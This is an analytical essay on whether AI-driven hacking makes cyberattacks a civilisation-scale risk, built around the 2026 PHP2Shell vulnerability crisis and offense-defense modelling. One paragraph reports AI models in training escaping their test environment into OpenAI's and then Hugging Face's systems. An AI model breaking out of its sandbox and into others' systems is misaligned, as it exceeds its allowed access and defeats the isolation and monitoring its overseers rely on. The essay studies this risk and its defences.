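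Attacks would also reach the threshold if they killed about 1.2 billion people, roughly twenty times the number who die from all causes in a normal year. Attacks on hospitals can kill. NotPetya disabled virtually every Windows computer in one group of Ukrainian hospitals, and WannaCry disrupted England's health service. But no plausible number of hospital attacks would come near that total. It would require something like the loss of power, clean water and food deliveries across several continents for months. Nobody has shown that hackers could cause this. The strongest reason to doubt it is that most cyberattacks leave the people, factories and roads in place, so recovery can begin at once.

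### Could the whole internet go down?

On October 23, 2026, the mathematician Olle Häggström warned in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* (2026) that the world might plausibly "lose the entire Internet" within months. He was writing two days into a crisis over PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites. Calif, which later built WeWorm, had used AI to build working exploits for PHP flaws. Researchers had found these flaws in 2024 and considered them impossible to exploit, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). Häggström extrapolated from this, Mythos and other events of the year. He also quoted Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, who expected things to get much worse and said that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months.

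A week later the outcome looked much milder. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) reported that the flaws had set off mass patching around the world, and Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. Government and news sites went offline only temporarily, according to van der Ceelen (2026) in *PHP vulnerabilities expose the risks of hidden dependencies*. One near miss does not refute a warning about the following months, particularly since Calif had reported these flaws privately and the next discoverer might not. But Häggström doesn't explain what would keep the internet down for years while engineers everywhere tried to rebuild it.

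A year earlier, in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, Halstead had said that his team leaned toward "cyber-chill takes", because even NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was not world-changing and other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. The security technologist Bruce Schneier was not worried either, partly because AI did poorly when someone just told it to break into a network. That reason is weaker now that a version of Mythos has completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Halstead is still right about past losses, but they date from a time when few people could make elite exploits.

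### Who would attack?

The best evidence that ordinary hackers would release worms comes from the years 1998 to 2005, when software was much easier to attack. Individuals regularly launched worms that infected thousands or millions of computers. ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in 2000 and corrupted documents, reached about 50 million machines and took one person an estimated two weeks to create. Some of the hackers wanted to cause destruction and others to prove their skill. These worms became rare after Microsoft and other companies improved email filtering and patching, which suggests that hackers lost the ability rather than the desire to release them.

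Halstead and Righetti count four to nine destructively motivated worms by lone hackers in this period, or about one a year. They conclude that at least one hobbyist would almost certainly launch a destructive worm in any given year if hobbyists could. This is strong evidence that some hackers are willing to cause trouble, but one worst-case worm a year is far fewer than 600. To match the damage from 600, willingness would have to be hundreds of times greater, or each attack far more damaging.

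Most of these hackers also stopped well short of mass destruction. Only four of the 17 major worms in the study's dataset, including WannaCry and NotPetya, wiped, encrypted or corrupted data. The creator of EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked NSA tools in 2017, gave it no destructive function and shut it down after press coverage. People like this are not part of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, though their mistakes could still cause expensive damage.

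Criminals who want money have even less reason to attack everyone at once. WannaCry's ransom accounts received only about $250,000, while North Korean hackers used targeted attacks to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million computers in 2008, attracted so much attention that the criminals behind it never used it for a major attack. Experts at a 2025 roundtable said criminals had been slow to adopt AI because phishing and stolen passwords already paid well, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026).

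Crime for profit looks more like Type-2b, in which many actors each gain from doing a little harm and the total is devastating. The total from cybercrime is large but far from devastating. Saxe cites estimates of $500 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 0.5 to 1% of world GDP, and guesses that it has grown by 10% a year. At that rate, a cost of $1 trillion would take more than 40 years to reach the devastating level of $60 trillion, even if the world economy didn't grow. If AI made criminals three times as productive, as Saxe thinks it may have made programmers, the cost might rise to $3 trillion, a twentieth of that level.

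States pose a different danger. A state that could prevent retaliation by hacking a rival's nuclear command system, the computers and communications through which leaders order a launch, would have the safe first strike that defines Type-2a. The deaths would come from nuclear weapons, and a large enough war could pass the 15% threshold. Even a mistaken belief in such an attack could be dangerous, because a government that fears losing its arsenal has a reason to use it early. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, worries more generally that somebody will persuade a leader that hacking can win a war, whether or not it can. Outsiders cannot say how likely any of this is, because nuclear command is so secret. AI could make it more likely, but the danger would come from a few nuclear powers rather than from hacking capability becoming widely available.

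An attack may also begin without anyone wanting it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was training broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Saxe, who did not work at OpenAI, says the company was running thousands of copies on tasks that take many hours. The models had already escaped into OpenAI's own systems a couple of times, and OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem. He believes that better isolation and human monitoring, both standard practice, would have prevented the break-in. Such an accident is closest to Type-0 in Bostrom's scheme. It weakens any estimate of risk that counts only willing people, because an attack could happen even if *w* were zero. But destroying the computers a model breaks into would not evidently help it finish its task, so a catastrophe would require a much worse accident than this one.

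## Does defense undercut the comparison with easy nukes?

Unlike a city facing Bostrom's homemade bomb, software can be defended, and what defenders learn from one attack can help them prevent the next. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the code, and it can often suggest a repair. Better AI therefore helps both sides, and its overall effect depends on how it changes the offense-defense balance, meaning how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them.

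### When both sides improve

In their 2019 paper *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth can favor offense at first and defense later. In an invasion, for example, when both armies are small, the defender cannot cover the whole border, and a somewhat larger attacking force finds more gaps. Once both armies are very large, the defender has troops everywhere and the attacker finds no gaps.

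The same thing can happen with software flaws, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose a program has *n* flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and a defender finds and fixes each one in time with probability *d*. If the two searches are independent, the attacker gets a usable flaw only where the attacker succeeds and the defender fails, which has probability *a*(1 − *d*) for each flaw. The chance of at least one usable flaw is

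$$P = 1 - (1 - a(1 - d))^n$$

With 100 flaws and equally good searchers, the results are:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 0.5 | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% |

The defender regains the advantage very late. Because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, the attacker's chance of success doesn't fall below half until each side finds about 99.3% of the flaws. AI could therefore make software less safe for years before making it much safer.

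Defenders must also get users to install the fixes. If users install only 90% of them, 0.9*d* replaces *d* in the formula, and the last figure in the table rises from 1% to nearly 100%. This assumes that every machine misses a random tenth of its fixes. If instead nine machines in ten install every fix and the tenth installs none, the attacker can break into almost all the neglected machines but still has only a 1% chance against the others. Real networks probably look more like this second case, which is better for society as a whole but still bad for the owners of the neglected machines.

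### PHP2Shell: discovery

The best test of these ideas so far is PHP2Shell, the pair of flaws in the PHP programming language that caused the alarm of October 2026. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that in 2024 a developer repairing something else noticed a problem with how PHP handles memory. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit it, but nobody could show how. Each possible repair risked breaking existing programs, letting attackers crash servers, or forcing changes to many add-ons maintained by others. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure".

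On July 30, 2026, Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that funds security work on open-source software. On August 11, Calif reported a working attack that let an anonymous visitor run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported it on August 24. The maintainers had known about the problem for two years, but the working exploit made them treat it as urgent, and everyone working on security at the PHP Foundation immediately made repairing PHP their top priority.

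Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It said it used only generally available models and no special tools (Constantin, 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first*), so an attacker could have bought the same help. But Calif also said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Calif researcher Ryan Austin used past PHP flaws to steer the search. A novice with the same subscription would probably not have got as far.

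### Leaks and shutdowns

The maintainers planned to release the fixes on October 22. Two days earlier, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person responsible had not known about any restrictions. The leak contained no technical details, but the maintainers moved the release up a day, to October 21. Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake. On the morning of the new release date, the software supplier Chainguard released repaired versions more than six hours early, so anyone who compared them with the old ones could start working out the flaws.

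Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the EU's cyber agency advised organizations to take systems offline. French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna were among those that shut down their websites until they had installed the fixes. Most of the visible disruption therefore came from defenders. Switching off a website for a day is an easy protection with no equivalent in Bostrom's story, although a hospital or a power company could not use it so easily.

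*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an Amazon decoy server recorded an attempt to use the flaws on October 17, before the leak. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

### Attempts and break-ins

Attempts rose sharply after the release. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by that evening. Three security companies counted far fewer confirmed break-ins.

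| Observer | Attempts | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|
| Wordfence, protecting more than 5 million WordPress sites, by October 22 | more than 74,000 blocked | none |
| GreyNoise, on its own decoy servers, by October 28 | 209,276 | 2 |
| Dream, investigating one attacker's activity on October 25 | 240 machines selected as targets | 25 |

The first row comes from *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026), and the second from *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026). Neither gives a success rate for ordinary servers. Wordfence counted only attacks on the sites it protects, and the two successes GreyNoise recorded came from a single attacker who broke into decoys.

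As of October 26, nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a real organization through the PHP2Shell flaws. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks had linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency, then withdrew the claim two days later. It also describes a researcher who recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys, which he had deliberately made easy to exploit.

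Dream's findings changed that two days later. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an attacker with suspected links to China who took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) instead reports 24 firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out of a network. Three of the machines belonged to a US government-affiliated network, where the attacker then collected login details.

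This attacker was skilled. The exploit was a private version built for one manufacturer's firewall, and the attacker combined it with a separate flaw in Linux. AI seems to have helped. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models, and the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI helped write them. None of this shows how much the models contributed, or whether the attacker could have succeeded without them.

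In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. We can't tell from the small number of confirmed break-ins, because the shutdowns and rapid patching may have prevented others. The head of the security company Trail of Bits said the company had an unpublished exploit that worked reliably on ordinary servers. If so, a skilled attacker could have done much more damage, and the world was protected partly because the flaws were hard to exploit.

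### Szilard's problem with a deadline

People disagree about how well the secrecy worked. Whittaker thinks it largely held and probably prevented many break-ins. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, agrees that the collaboration was in some ways a model, but says it broke down "at the moment of truth". Both views fit the timeline, since the participants kept the flaws out of public view for ten weeks and then made several mistakes in the last two days. The attempt on October 17 suggests at least one outsider knew about the flaws earlier, and Whittaker suggests such attackers either stole the information or found the flaws themselves.

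Szilard could not have kept an easy bomb secret, partly because others would have discovered it independently. Software flaws are also rediscovered quickly. Wiz reported its findings 13 days after Calif. OpenAI's same-day report is weaker evidence of independence, because OpenAI was also funding Calif's audit. Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so people who search the same code with the same models may well find the same flaws. A company that learns of a serious flaw should assume somebody else will find it soon.

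But the PHP maintainers needed to keep their secret only until people had installed the fixes, whereas Szilard would have had to keep his forever. Rediscovery can even help defenders. If attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, each repair is more likely to remove one that an attacker already holds, so the attacker has fewer usable flaws than the formula predicts. In the extreme case where both sides find exactly the same half of the flaws and the defenders fix theirs first, the attacker has none left.

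As with WordPress in July, new exploits appeared within hours of the patches, and attackers used them on Amazon's decoys almost immediately. Many organizations allow seven or 30 days to install a critical fix, but Amazon argues that they should now measure the time in hours.

### Why fixes arrive late

Two days after the October release, another PHP flaw that let attackers run code became public. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the maintainers planned to fix it in their November update, almost four weeks after the disclosure. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November 19 update fixed seven critical flaws, including one left by the incomplete PHP2Shell repair. Another flaw, phpAfterShell, was reported on November 23. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire,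 2026) describes it as reopening the earlier route of attack. Users who had rushed to install the October fixes had to keep updating.

AI also creates work for maintainers. Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team check and group the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time and money. Whittaker says that reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies contribute too little to software they depend on.

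Some machines never get a fix. PHP's maintainers released patches only for version 8.2 and later, and many servers run older versions. The firewalls that Dream investigated ran version 8.0, so their owners depended on the manufacturer for a fix. WeChat was much easier to protect because Tencent could block the WeWorm exploit for all its users, whereas no single company controls the millions of servers that run PHP.

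Large organizations can pay people to install fixes overnight. A small clinic or a town's water company may have no security staff, and may be afraid that an update will break equipment it needs. AI could do some of this work, but the organization has to buy the tool, trust it and let it change important systems. This is often hardest for the organizations that are already late to install fixes.

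### Repairing code and proving it safe

Automated repair was improving even before the models of 2026. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, teams built systems that found and fixed flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task, so even a poorly funded project could afford to run such a system. The project would still need someone to review the repairs, and the dispute over PHP's memory problem shows that choosing a repair can be harder than writing one.

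A more ambitious approach is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a particular property. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are reusable components of larger programs. A computer can check every step of these proofs. In some cases, Claude first had to fix flaws it found along the way. Such work used to be so slow that the proofs for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

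Unlike searching, a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found, so it lowers *n* in the formula as well as helping the defender search. Both flaws in PHP2Shell were memory errors, which proofs can exclude. But each proof covers only the property and conditions its author specified. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake.

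The gains will also be small until proofs cover a great deal of code. If each side finds half the flaws, cutting their number from 100 to 10 still leaves the attacker a 94% chance of having a usable one. The 123 libraries are a tiny fraction of the software in use. The approach is most promising for new code, because developers can check it before attackers can search it, but old code will remain the main problem for years.

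### How much time does restricted access buy?

If AI helps attackers first and defenders later, defenders need protection during the years in between, and restricting the best models is one way to provide it. Halstead and Righetti's survey covered two such measures, safeguards on AI models and early access for defenders, four months before everyone else. Four months is also the low end of AISI's estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up, so a much longer head start would be hard to keep.

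PHP gives some idea of what defenders can do in four months. The maintainers took 71 days to get from Calif's report to the first patches, even though they worked through weekends and already knew the code. The November update, which corrected the first repair, came on day 100. Even if somebody found the flaws on the first day of a four-month head start, everyone would have only about three weeks left to install the fixes. PHP was an unusually difficult case, since many flaws have simple repairs. But defenders would have to fix thousands of programs at once, often with the same few people reviewing the repairs.

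A head start also works only while no other company sells a comparable model. Anthropic announced its restrictions on Mythos in April. By July, Kues had built his WordPress exploit with a model that OpenAI sold to ordinary subscribers, and Calif's work on PHP began the same month. Mythos may still have been better at hacking, but attackers do not need the best model if a cheaper one can find a flaw that nobody has fixed.

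Safeguards have a similar weakness, since Dream's attacker could choose among tools or models from three companies. Safeguards can still deter people with little skill or patience, and monitoring accounts gives a company some chance of noticing an attack. Both are worth having for a few extra months, if defenders use that time to repair the most widely used software.

### Is this enough without mass surveillance?

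Bostrom thought a general solution to Type-1 vulnerabilities would need policing that could stop almost every attempt. Nothing AI companies or governments did during the PHP crisis came close to that. To stop someone who runs a downloaded model on rented computers, a government would have to monitor private computing everywhere, a digital version of Bostrom's Panopticon.

Whether such monitoring is necessary depends on how much damage a missed attack would do. A single missed release of Bostrom's biological weapon could kill billions. By GovAI's damage estimates, defenders could miss many computer worm attacks and the damage would still be far below Bostrom's threshold, so measures far weaker than the Panopticon might be enough.

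Patching and verification also need no surveillance of the public. They work by making protection affordable, which is one of the ways Bostrom says a vulnerability can close. Giving defenders early access is a small example of the differential technological development he favors. That approach works for long only if protection is not inherently much harder than attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe give some reason to think software meets this condition, but they do not say when defense will gain the advantage.

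Machines that nobody updates are the hardest part of the problem. Governments could require manufacturers to support their products for longer, or internet providers could disconnect devices with known dangerous flaws. These policies would be costly, and some would cut off people who cannot afford a replacement. Still, the policies would be much less intrusive than watching everyone who owns a computer.
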